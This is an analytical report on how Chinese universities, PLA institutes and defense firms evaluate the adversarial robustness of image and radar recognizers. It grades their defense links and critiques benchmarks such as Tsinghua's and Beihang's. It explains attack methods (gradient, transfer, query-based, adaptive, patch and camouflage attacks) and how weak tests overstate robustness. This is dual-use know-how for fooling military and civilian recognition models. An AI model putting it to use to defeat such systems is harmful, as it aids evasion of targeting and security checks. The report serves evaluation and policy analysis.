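# Adversarial robustness evaluation in Chinese defense-linked AI research

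## Adversarial testing and what counts as a defense link

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. To evaluate it, a tester alters inputs as an attacker would, runs the model on them and counts the errors. Chinese universities, military institutes, defense firms and technology companies work on the robustness of image recognizers, radar classifiers and programs that choose actions in simulated combat.

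An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Tsinghua University in Beijing, includes a photo of the Alps that an image classifier labeled "Alps" with 94.39% confidence. After Dong added a pattern, multiplied by 0.06 so that people would not notice it, the classifier labeled the photo "dog" with 99.99% confidence. The same method made it label a pufferfish "crab" with 100.00% confidence. Researchers had known about this effect for seven years when Dong wrote, and it occurs even in models that do well on ordinary photographs. In both of Dong's cases, the classifier was more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one, so a low confidence score would not have warned the user.

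### Why ordinary test accuracy misses this

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that the developers held back from training, usually from the same source as the training images. It can miss failures that an attacker would find by searching for images the model gets wrong. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, calculate how many images are possible for VGG-16, a standard recognition network. Its input is a color image of 224 by 224 pixels with 8 bits per color value, which allows 2 to the power 1,204,224 different images. Any training set covers almost none of them. On one account that they cite, adversarial examples sit in low-probability pockets that random sampling around a real image rarely hits, so a large and honestly collected test set can still contain none.

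*A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) covers the competing explanations for why such tiny changes matter and concludes that there is no agreed one. The best known can be worked out on paper for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 color values in the image. If every value moves by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the score, the shifts add up. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels. If all the weights have equal magnitude, the aligned change moves the score roughly √150,528, or about 390, times as much as the random noise. Real networks are not linear, though, and Li and colleagues report the objection that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Other researchers they cite attribute these examples to the shape of the boundary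 between classes.

### The threat model

A robustness figure cannot be interpreted without the tester's threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

An attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder. Sun and colleagues ran a targeted attack on radar images and got VGG-16 to label a BTR-70 armored personnel carrier as a ZIL-131 truck.

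Attackers' knowledge of the model varies widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the reason for testing under this assumption is that it exposes the system to a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can still query the model, sending it inputs and reading its answers, as Dong did against Tencent's commercial face-verification service. Those who cannot query it rely on transfer attacks, which they build on one model and use against another. Xu, Lu and Wang (2025) explain in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* that transfer works because an example that causes one model to err may also cause a different model to err.

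Transfer attacks are probably the most worrying kind for weapons. An enemy can hardly send thousands of trial images to a missile seeker and read its outputs, but it can train its own recognizer on similar targets and hope that whatever fools the recognizer also fools the seeker. White-box results are still relevant because armies capture equipment and steal software.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must defeat. NIST counts it under white-box attacks, but it deserves separate attention because so many published defenses have failed against it. Dong describes how this happens. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. A defender who compresses each image as a JPEG before classification adds a step whose gradient can't be computed, so the standard attack fails and the model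 looks robust. An attacker who knows about the compression can substitute an approximate gradient for that step and succeed again. Testing a defense only against attacks designed before it existed is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

### The budget and the attack formula

What the attacker is able to change needs a limit, since anyone can defeat a recognizer by painting over the whole picture. The perturbation budget is the largest change to the input that a test allows. With it, the basic attack is a short formula:

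$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $y$ its correct label. The model is $f$, and $\theta$ stands for its internal parameters, which stay fixed during the attack. The change that the attacker adds is $\delta$, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of that change on some chosen scale. The budget is $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small; the attack leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the wanted wrong label and minimizes instead. (Sun and colleagues give the same definition, but their general equation prints a minimum where their explanation calls for a maximum.)

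The subscript $p$ indicates how the tester measures the size of the change to an image. With $p = \infty$, no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the two images, and with $p = 0$, to the number of pixels that change. Readers need to know the scale of the pixel values to compare limits across tests. Sun and colleagues set a limit of 0.3 in a test on vehicles and 16 in a test on ships, both with $p = \infty$. A limit of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, it is about 0.1% of the range, and 16 is about 6%.

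Physical attacks fit the formula less well. An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to part of an image or object that causes a model to err. It may completely change the few pixels it covers and leave the rest untouched, so the sensible budget is the patch's area. Adversarial camouflage covers an object's surface and has to work from many angles, so its limits are practical, such as what a printer or paint shop can reproduce.

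The formula specifies the worst change within the budget, but attack algorithms only approximate it. Li and colleagues note that finding the exact smallest harmful change is an NP-complete problem, which in practice rules out exact answers for large networks. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, but when an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. This makes robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly under attack, an upper limit on the share that would survive the best possible attack.

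### Attacks, bad weather and poisoned data

Fog, sensor noise, blur and compression also degrade recognition, but they are not chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a model that copes with them may still fail under attack. Li and colleagues distinguish general robustness, meaning stable function under all sorts of disturbance, from adversarial robustness. They score about 35 measures on how closely each relates to adversarial robustness, and they rate error under natural noise as related but not strictly adversarial.

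Vulnerability to adversarial changes and sensitivity to random noise can be hard to tell apart in a single example. Sun and colleagues trained VGG-16 on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles, and tested it on an image of a BMP-2, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle. The model labeled the clean image correctly but mislabeled a copy with an adversarial change and copies with two kinds of random noise. These errors show that the model is fragile, but not how much the attacker's search contributed. To measure that, a tester has to use random noise of the same size as a control, over many images.

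Evasion and poisoning attacks happen at different times. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, or tampers with the model's parameters, during training, so that the finished model is already faulty. According to NIST, a backdoor attack combines both. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model to trigger the error.

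Sun and colleagues consider evasion a greater threat than poisoning in security-sensitive fields, because attackers there can seldom access the training data. But they also point out that a model that keeps learning after deployment may take in adversarial examples as training data, and that a pre-trained model from outside can bring poisoned data with it.

### Grading the defense link

The same dataset and the same attack code can serve an officer's paper and a civilian student's, so technical content says little about who the work is for. Documents say more. The largest public collection comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, who gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They looked closely at the 338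 organizations that won at least two. With their data and a few other records, defense links fall into five grades, from the closest to the loosest:

- Authors in PLA institutions. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha is a PLA university, and both Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues give it as their address. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's central research academy, belongs here too. For this grade the byline is the evidence.
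- State defense firms. The China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a rocket builder, is part of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC). McFaul and colleagues describe CASC as a major producer of missile systems and count it among the state firms that each won 26 or more of the contracts. They credit subsidiaries' contracts to the parent, so that count does not show that the launch-vehicle academy won any itself.
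- Universities with large defense programs. Beihang University in Beijing is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that work closely with the PLA. McFaul and colleagues found 114 contracts among the seven and placed Beihang among the 15 top suppliers of any kind.
- Civilian universities and companies with a recorded military contract or partner. Tsinghua won seven of the contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data, and it has cooperation agreements with CASC and with a second state missile and space group.
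- Civilian work that the military could use, with no link shown. The AI company RealAI starts here. Li and colleagues open their review with its 2019 demonstration, in which a processed face photo, printed and stuck to a pair of glasses, unlocked 19 models of commercial phone. A citation by NUDT authors shows that they knew of the work, not that RealAI did it for them. A contract or a named military partner would move the company up.

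Tsinghua is hard to classify because the evidence of a military link is much stronger for one group there than the university's grade suggests. CNAS's *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) translates an article by You Zheng, then a vice president of the university. You Zheng wrote that the team of Zhang Bo, a senior AI researcher, had undertaken a project on AI for human-machine combat operations. A science commission under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, provided over 100 million yuan (about 15 million US dollars at the time) for the project. You Zheng also praised the team's work on adversarial attack and defense and named Zhu Jun as a member. Zhu later supervised Dong's thesis, and Zhang sat on the committee that examined it. You Zheng did not write that the military project paid for the adversarial work, so the record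 supports a military link for the group but does not show whether any given paper from it had a military sponsor.

Contract titles also need careful reading. One of Tsinghua's seven contracts is for software that generates "AI adversarial" virtual targets for drones, and McFaul and colleagues suggest that it may help to stress-test drone targeting. The Chinese word in the title, *duikang*, is both the machine-learning term for "adversarial" and the everyday military word for confrontation between two sides, so the software might produce adversarial examples or simulated opponents. Beijing Jiaotong University, another civilian institution, won a contract for a module to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), with an environment for verification. McFaul and colleagues think this module is likely to be used to assess robustness, and the contract's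 title supports that interpretation.

It is easier to grade an institution's defense links than a paper's. Xu and colleagues wrote their survey at Wuhan University, which is among the contract winners, but the survey is a general introduction with civilian funding. Civilian funding does not rule out a defense link, since both NUDT reviews acknowledge the National Natural Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The absence of a contract is also weak evidence that there is no link, because McFaul and colleagues had only public notices, which omit classified purchases, and a set from early 2023 was missing.

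### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark on digital images can rank models under one stated threat model, but its attacker edits pixels directly, which an enemy cannot do to a camera it does not control. Physical experiments add distance, lighting and printing errors, but usually for only a few objects and models, and the results of a simulation depend on the quality of the simulator. DARPA, the US defense research agency, makes a similar complaint about the whole field in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), noting that most demonstrations come from laboratories where the researchers control the data and can see inside the model. Product documents show what a company offers for sale, and a contract notice shows that somebody bought something under a given title. Requests for proposals come earlier in the process, and Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026)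 read thousands of them in *China's Military AI Wish List* as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. A standard specifies what a tester should do, but only a test report shows that anyone did it. Articles by military authors, including those on attacking an enemy's AI, are good evidence of what their writers propose but weak evidence of what the PLA has fielded.

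## University benchmarks on digital images

A robustness benchmark fixes the images, models, attacks and scoring method so that different defenses are tested in the same way. Tsinghua and Beihang have each published one for image classifiers, and both benchmarks use only digital images.

### The Tsinghua benchmark

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which they presented at a computer-vision conference in 2020. Dong, the lead author, wrote the thesis with the Alps photo under Zhu Jun, who is also an author of the paper. Another author worked at RealAI, which sells robustness-testing software. The paper gives self-driving cars, healthcare and finance as examples of security-sensitive uses and does not mention defense.

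The 15 attacks use only 12 distinct algorithms, because three appear both as white-box attacks and as transfer attacks. The 16 models cover only 13 distinct defenses, because two are undefended networks included for comparison and JPEG compression appears twice.

Eight of the models classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photos in ten classes, and the benchmark uses all 10,000 of its test images. The other eight classify ImageNet, a collection of larger photos in 1,000 classes, from which Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random. The attacks fall into four groups according to what the attacker can see:

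- White-box (five attacks). The simplest, FGSM, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the model's error. BIM takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It had 20 steps in the white-box tests.
- Transfer (four attacks). These run the same kind of calculation on a substitute model.
- Score-based (four attacks). The attacker sends images to the model and reads the probability it assigns to each class. NES, for example, adds faint random patterns to the image and estimates the gradient from the way the probabilities shift. The limit was 20,000 queries per image. NES used 200 for each step, so it could take about 100 steps.
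- Decision-based (two attacks). The attacker sees only the winning label. These attacks start from an image that the model already mislabels and move it toward the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

Most attacks had untargeted and targeted versions, with a random wrong class as the target, and ran under limits on both the largest single pixel change and the Euclidean distance from the original image. Adversarial training, the best-known defense, adds attacked images to the training data. Two of the CIFAR-10 models, PGD-AT and TRADES, and three of the ImageNet models were trained this way. Other defenses compress the image first, add random noise inside the network, or combine several networks. A few are certified, meaning they come with a proof that no change within a small size limit can alter the label.

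### Counting successes

Dong and colleagues define robust accuracy over all $N$ test images. If $C$ is the classifier, $x_i^{adv}$ the attacked version of image $i$ and $y_i$ its correct label, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i^{adv}) = y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For untargeted attacks, they count the success rate only over the images that the model had right to begin with. For targeted attacks, they count it over all the images. Two success rates from the same paper can therefore have different denominators.

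Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 540 after it. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 54%. The attack caused errors on 360 of the 900 images the model had labeled correctly, so the attack's success rate is 40%. Dividing the 360 by all 1,000 images gives 36% instead, and counting every wrong answer, including the 100 that were wrong before the attack, gives 46%. If the attack does not correct any of the model's mistakes, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, which here is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

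The choice of figure can change which of two defenses looks better, and so can the budget. In this made-up case, defense A is the model from the example at a budget of 4/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Budget | Robust accuracy, A | Robust accuracy, B | Attack success, A | Attack success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 76% | 66% | 15.6% | 17.5% |
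| 4/255 | 54% | 50% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 34% | 77.8% | 57.5% |

Defense A does better on both measures at 2/255, and defense B does better on both at 8/255. At 4/255, A has the higher robust accuracy, but B has the lower attack success rate because it had fewer correct answers before the attack. An author who tested only at 2/255 could honestly report that A is the better defense, and a buyer who expects a stronger attacker would then wrongly choose A.

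### The two robustness curves

To avoid this, Dong and colleagues plot curves, the first of which shows accuracy against perturbation budget. For each image, they search for the smallest budget $\varepsilon_i$ at which the attack works by trying a value and then repeatedly halving the interval. The height of the curve at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose $\varepsilon_i$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. The median of the $\varepsilon_i$, which earlier studies reported on its own, is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%.

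Of the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, TRADES is more accurate than PGD-AT at a perturbation budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Under BIM, the median budget that causes a misclassification is 0.037 for TRADES and 0.030 for PGD-AT, so both models misclassify more than half the images at 0.05. The reversal therefore has modest practical importance, since it concerns only the minority of images they still classify correctly.

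The second curve plots accuracy against attack strength, measured in steps or queries, at a fixed perturbation budget. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, it is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues give the example of two models whose accuracy falls to zero, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. Their final accuracy is the same, but the difference matters to an attacker limited to a few tries. The curve also shows whether the attack ran long enough. If accuracy is still falling at the right-hand end, the attack stopped too early and the last value overstates the model's robustness.

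### What the benchmark found

The CIFAR-10 results for untargeted attacks at a budget of 8/255 are worth giving in some detail, because the most useful lessons come from reading across the rows. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Model | Clean | FGSM, white-box | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES, queries | NATTACK, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
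| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Convex (certified) | 66.3 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| RSE (random noise) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP (three networks) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepDefense | 79.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

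Twenty steps of BIM reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 92.6% to zero. Adversarial training was the most effective defense, and Dong and colleagues found that it also helped against kinds of change that the models had not trained on. On ImageNet, the strongest model under white-box attack combined adversarial training with added denoising layers. Adversarial training took longer and usually caused some loss of accuracy on clean images.

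The benchmark can't show exactly how large that loss is, because the models differ in more than their defenses. Dong and colleagues used the code and trained models that each defense's inventors had released. This protected them from the criticism that they had implemented a defense badly, but it meant comparing a 56-layer network without a defense to larger adversarially trained ones. The DeepDefense network had only five layers, so its zeros may reflect the network as much as the method.

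Newer attacks designed to transfer well between networks, including one by Dong, did no better than plain BIM on CIFAR-10 but outperformed it on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suspect that on large images BIM "overfits" the substitute network, finding changes that exploit that network's quirks rather than weaknesses it shares with the target.

These results are all for models from 2019, and newer defenses have since outperformed the best of them. In a later Beihang test on CIFAR-10, a model defended with AWP correctly classified 50.3% of images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 35.5% for one defended with TRADES.

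### How a weak test flatters a model

The same table shows several ways a defense can score well without being robust. In a test using only FGSM, ADP and PGD-AT tie at 56.0%. Under BIM, PGD-AT keeps 48.3% and ADP falls to 12.2%. The Tsinghua group that produced the benchmark also developed ADP, so it reported a weak result for its own method.

RSE adds random noise inside the network, so the same image gets slightly different probabilities each time. This hides the gradient from NES, which compares the probabilities for two almost identical images, because the noise drowns out the difference between them. RSE therefore keeps 79.7% accuracy under NES, by far the best figure in that column. Under BIM it keeps 23.5%, because the white-box attacker knows about the noise and can average the gradient over many runs. NATTACK, like NES, only queries the model, but it learns what sort of change tends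 to work instead of estimating a gradient, and it reduces RSE's accuracy to 48.6%.

Such noise could still be of some use against an enemy who can only query the model, but a tester who reported only the 79.7% would be reporting only that one algorithm failed.

This kind of error is evident when a black-box attack does more damage than the best white-box attack within the same budget, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. This happens for three of the eight CIFAR-10 models in the Tsinghua results. For TRADES, the gap is only one percentage point. JPEG compression keeps about 3% accuracy under the best white-box attack and none under NATTACK. ADP keeps 12.2% under the best white-box attack and 2.4% under NATTACK, so the white-box figure overstated its robustness about fivefold.

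Transfer tests are the hardest to interpret. In the transfer column, the network with no defense scores 70.3% and PGD-AT scores 70.2%, but this does not mean that adversarial training is useless. Dong and colleagues built nearly all their transfer attacks on TRADES, since examples from weaker models rarely fooled the adversarially trained ones. Attacks built on TRADES apparently work poorly against an ordinary network.

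*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Beihang's benchmark, reported the opposite result on the same image set. It used Inception-v3, an ordinary network, as the substitute for building transfer attacks. The undefended model fell to 20.9% accuracy, while the adversarially trained one kept 77.1%. The two groups also used different target networks and slightly different attacks, so the substitute may not explain the whole gap, though it is probably the main reason. This is a problem for testing weapons, where transfer attacks are the main worry, because a tester does not know which substitute the enemy will build.

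### The quarrel with DeepSec

DeepSec, an earlier platform for the same job, had 16 attacks and 13 defenses when its developers presented it in 2019. Dong and colleagues list three flaws in it, crediting a critique by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defenses. DeepSec tested defenses with adversarial examples made against undefended models, contained some incorrect implementations, and scored each defense by its average over many attacks.

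Testing with examples made for an undefended model turns every test into a transfer test, with the problems just described. Averaging across attacks is wrong because an attacker doesn't pick attacks at random. In the Tsinghua figures for the 11 attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the worst result is 23.5% for RSE and 32.9% for Convex, so an attacker who can choose would do more damage to RSE. The averages rank the two the other way, with RSE at 51.1% and Convex at 43.8%.

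The Tsinghua design avoids most of this. It runs white-box attacks directly against the defended model and treats transfer attacks as a separate category. It uses the models built by each defense's inventors and reports results for each attack separately. Where a defense obscures the gradient, the attack uses an approximate gradient instead, or an averaged one if the defense is random. Dong and colleagues say these substitutions allow the white-box attacks to find the models' worst-case robustness.

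Their own ADP results do not support that last claim. They used the same attack settings against every defense and left the effect of those settings to future work. If the attack is weak, the curve shows only how well a defense resists a weak attack. A truly adaptive test would have involved studying ADP, noticing that so many images were still classified correctly after 20 steps of BIM, and adjusting the attack until the white-box result was at least as damaging as the black-box one.

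Separate results for each attack also don't show how well a model withstands an attacker who tries several. If two attacks each leave 540 of 1,000 images correctly classified, as few as 80 may survive both, because the attacks can succeed on different images. A strict score would count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. The specific criticisms of DeepSec therefore don't apply to this benchmark, but much of the general criticism, that fixed tests overstate robustness, still does.

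### ARES 2.0

The benchmark's open library, now at version 2.0, is on the code-sharing site GitHub under the Tsinghua group's account, thu-ml. The *ARES 2.0* README gives the full name as Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. The library attacks image classifiers and object detectors, runs adversarial training and supplies adversarially trained models. Users can distribute both training and testing across several machines.

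Object detection is the addition that matters most for military uses. A classifier gives a whole image one label, while a detector has to find each object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it, which is closer to what a drone's camera has to do. A detector may miss a tank, call it a truck or report a tank in an empty field, and these mistakes have different consequences. The formula for robust accuracy above does not apply, because there is no single correct label per image. Testers usually use mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects with false ones. An attack can lower this score by causing any of these mistakes, so a commander cannot tell from the drop alone whether the attacker hid a real target or created a false one.

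The README contains no scores for classifiers or detectors. It includes a request to cite the 2020 paper as covering all the models, attacks and defenses in the library, which can't be right for the detectors because the paper tested only classifiers. ARES 2.0 is therefore evidence of what anyone with the code can now measure, and the 2020 benchmark's published scores should not be treated as results for detectors.

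### Beihang's framework and its 23 metrics

Guo and colleagues think that the trouble with robustness testing lies partly in its dependence on accuracy. Two models with the same robust accuracy may differ in how confident they are when wrong, or in how close their correct answers come to failing. Their framework therefore adds measures of the test images and of the model's insides. The paper counts 23 metrics, although its own overview table has 24 rows:

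| Group | Rows | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data: neuron coverage | 3 | How much of the network's range of activity the test images trigger |
| Data: visibility | 3 | How easily a person would notice the changes |
| Model behavior: accuracy and confidence | 6 | Correct answers before and after attack, and confidence in right and wrong labels |
| Model behavior: corruption | 3 | Errors under noise, blur, snow and the like |
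| Model behavior: effect of a defense | 4 | What changes on ordinary images after someone adds the defense |
| Model structure | 5 | Distance to the point where the label changes, and how strongly neurons react |

The data-side metrics grade the test and not the model. Neuron coverage borrows an idea from software testing, where a test suite that never runs half the code is a poor one. The tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training images and divides that range into 100 sections. If $S_j^n$ is section $j$ of neuron $n$, and there are $|N|$ neurons in all, coverage is

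$$\frac{\text{number of sections } S_j^n \text{ reached by at least one test image}}{100 \times |N|}.$$

Two related metrics count how many neurons the test pushes outside the range of outputs seen in training. The visibility metrics measure the relative size of the change, the structural similarity of the original and altered images, and the change weighted by its surroundings. The weighting is used because people notice changes more easily in smooth areas than in textured ones.

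In the experiments, coverage does little to separate good tests from bad ones, so a tester could have high coverage and still miss most of the failures. On CIFAR-10, coverage lies between 83.0% and 93.2% for every reported model and attack. The one-step FGSM reaches 89.1% on the undefended network, about four points below the strongest attack.

Some of the paper's conclusions also do not match its tables. Guo and colleagues write that attacks limiting the largest pixel change are harder to see than the other kinds. Their CIFAR-10 figures show the reverse on every visibility metric. These attacks changed the undefended network's images by 5.4% on average, compared with 1.9% and 0.7% for the other two kinds, and the results were less similar to the originals. They also write that TRADES is the most robust model on small datasets against almost all attacks, but in their main CIFAR-10 table AWP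 is more robust under every white-box attack.

The model-side metrics are more useful, especially when two of them give conflicting results. One of them, empirical boundary distance, is the shortest distance an image must move, across a set of random directions, before its label changes. Another version counts the steps an actual attack needs to change the label. On ImageNet, a defense called ALP has the largest distance in random directions of the five models compared, 45.2, but an attack needs only 3.0 steps to change its label, and its accuracy under the corresponding white-box attack is 0.4%. The undefended network also scores fairly well in random directions, at 35.2, but misclassifies every image under attack. A random direction is almost never the one an attacker would choose. Guo and colleagues rightly recommend the random-direction version for measuring robustness to random noise.

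The confidence metrics, unlike accuracy, show that when an attack succeeds, some adversarially trained models give the wrong label high confidence and the right one a low probability, much as undefended models do. A system that passes doubtful cases to a human operator would not pass these on. Comparisons between models need caution because the averages cover only successful attacks, so each model's figure comes from a different set of images.

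On ImageNet, the best defended model in the white-box comparison correctly classified 6.8% of images under attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel, and 1.5% under AutoAttack. Models that score well on CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller than those from military sensors, may therefore misclassify nearly all larger images when attacked.

The paper defines white-box adversarial accuracy as the share of images the model gets wrong, but its tables evidently report the share it gets right, because an undefended network scores 0.0. One decision-based attack also reduces all five CIFAR-10 models to exactly 0.0% accuracy, including AWP, which classifies at least half the images correctly under every white-box attack. The most likely explanation is that this attack had no effective limit on how much the altered image could differ from the original. It starts from an image that already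 fools the model, so without such a limit it succeeds every time.

### Chongming and national defense

The framework runs on an open platform called AISafety, or Chongming (重明) in Chinese. Guo and colleagues list 15 adversarial attacks, 19 corruptions and 10 defenses in it, in addition to the metrics. Users can connect models written in Java, C or Python, because each model runs in its own container with a standard format for inputs and outputs. They can also add their own attacks and hold competitions. A simulated environment covers self-driving cars and automatic checkouts. The Tsinghua benchmark has no corruptions. Including them is an advantage, because Guo and colleagues found that TRADES was vulnerable to them despite its adversarial training.

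Beihang University's introduction to the project mentions national defense once, listing it with public security and finance as fields in which AI has made great progress and is widely used. It names no military user or weapon. The project's stated aims are quality standards, tools that locate faults in a model, and demonstrations in image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis.

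A sentence like that is common in Chinese grant writing and is weak evidence of a defense link. Beihang's place among the Seven Sons is better evidence, and the byline of the 2021 paper may be too. One author lists the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation as an address, but that name does not identify the lab's parent organization. Two others are at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which at least shows that people who write standards contributed to the metrics.

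### Contests as benchmarks

A contest is a benchmark that invites outsiders to supply the attacks or the defenses. It can correct the main weakness of a fixed test, which is that the attacks don't adapt to the defense. Entrants who can study a defense and keep submitting attacks will adapt to it, and the best entry is a tougher test than a standard BIM run. The weakness remains if entrants build the defenses and the organizers attack them with a fixed set of algorithms, because entrants can tune their models to those algorithms.

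Tsinghua and Alibaba ran a robustness contest in 2021. Members of the Tsinghua group later published *Competition on robust deep learning* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a short article on the format.

The "Huiyan Action" (慧眼行动, roughly "keen eye") national challenge for intelligent algorithms has a much closer military link. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, used the contest's images to test a patch attack in *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method*. They name the hosts as NUDT, the PLA university, and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society. The dataset has 26,200 training images and 1,200 test images covering 20 target classes, including helicopters, airliners, early-warning aircraft, amphibious assault ships, main battle tanks and howitzers.

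Yang and colleagues give neither the rules nor the dates of the contest. The journal received their paper in November 2024 and a revision in April 2025, so the data must have been available by the later date. The title contains the ambiguous word *duikang*, so the entrants may have attacked each other's recognizers or simply competed for the best accuracy, and the dataset alone is consistent with both readings.

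The sponsor is also uncertain. The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission (军委装备发展部), which oversees weapons procurement, leads an innovation program that is also called "Huiyan Action". Its 2023 call for entries, *2023年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告* (2023), invited universities, private firms and state laboratories to submit inventions with important military uses that had not yet received equipment funding. Entrants had to submit their files on disc through channels for classified material by June 30. The call does not mention an algorithm contest, and Yang and colleagues do not mention the department. The shared name makes a connection plausible, but it is weak evidence that the department was the sponsor.

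Other contests show that such an arrangement would be normal. Clay (2021), in *The PLA's AI Competitions*, describes a 2020 contest in which algorithms planned a joint assault on islands. The Equipment Development Department organized it, and NUDT was one of three institutions that ran it. Between August and December of the same year, the PLA's Rocket Force and a missile-guidance institute held an image-recognition contest. Entrants had to recognize images against simple and complex backgrounds, interpret remote-sensing pictures and align images from different sensors. Clay sees this as a clear sign of intent to use AI for precision strikes. None of the five subjects Clay lists is deliberate deception, so the contest measured recognition in difficult conditions, not adversarial robustness. Clay also warns that outsiders may never see the key data from such events and suggests following the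 winners' employers instead.

The Huiyan dataset is valuable because it has military classes, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely lack, but it is small for a benchmark. With 1,200 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling margin of error of about three percentage points. If the 20 classes are equal in size, each has 60 test images, and the margin for a single class, such as main battle tanks, grows to about 13 points.

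## Camouflage experiments against cameras

In a digital benchmark, an attacker edits the pixels of a finished image, but someone hiding a truck from a drone can change only the truck or the ground around it. The light, angle and camera then affect how much of that change reaches the recognizer. Several Chinese groups with defense links have tested patches and camouflage under conditions closer to these physical ones, mostly on cars and sometimes on aircraft and ships. Their physical tests used toys and other small models, so none of the success rates below comes from a full-size military vehicle.

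### From an image to a painted vehicle

Researchers usually start with a digital test, pasting the camouflage pattern into existing photographs. The pattern keeps the exact colors the computer calculated and normally faces the camera.

Next, they wrap the pattern around a 3D computer model of the vehicle and take pictures with a virtual camera. The viewing angle now matters, since from behind the vehicle the hood is hidden and the sides look like narrow strips. Distance matters too, because a pattern that fills half the picture at close range may shrink to a few dozen pixels from far away and lose its fine detail. The simulated sun brightens one side of the vehicle and leaves the other in shadow, but the pattern's own colors are still exact.

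When researchers print a camouflage pattern and stick it on a scale model, it looks different on camera than it did on the screen. A printer can't reproduce every screen color, the way paper reflects light affects the pattern's appearance, and the camera adds noise and adjusts the colors. A full-size test adds haze, vibration, dirt and long viewing distances, which can't be scaled down with the vehicle.

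Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark for physical attacks, write the difference as a formula. In a digital attack, the model receives the image $x$ plus the attacker's change $\delta$. In a physical attack, it receives

$$x + T_{P2D}\big(T_{D2P}(\delta)\big),$$

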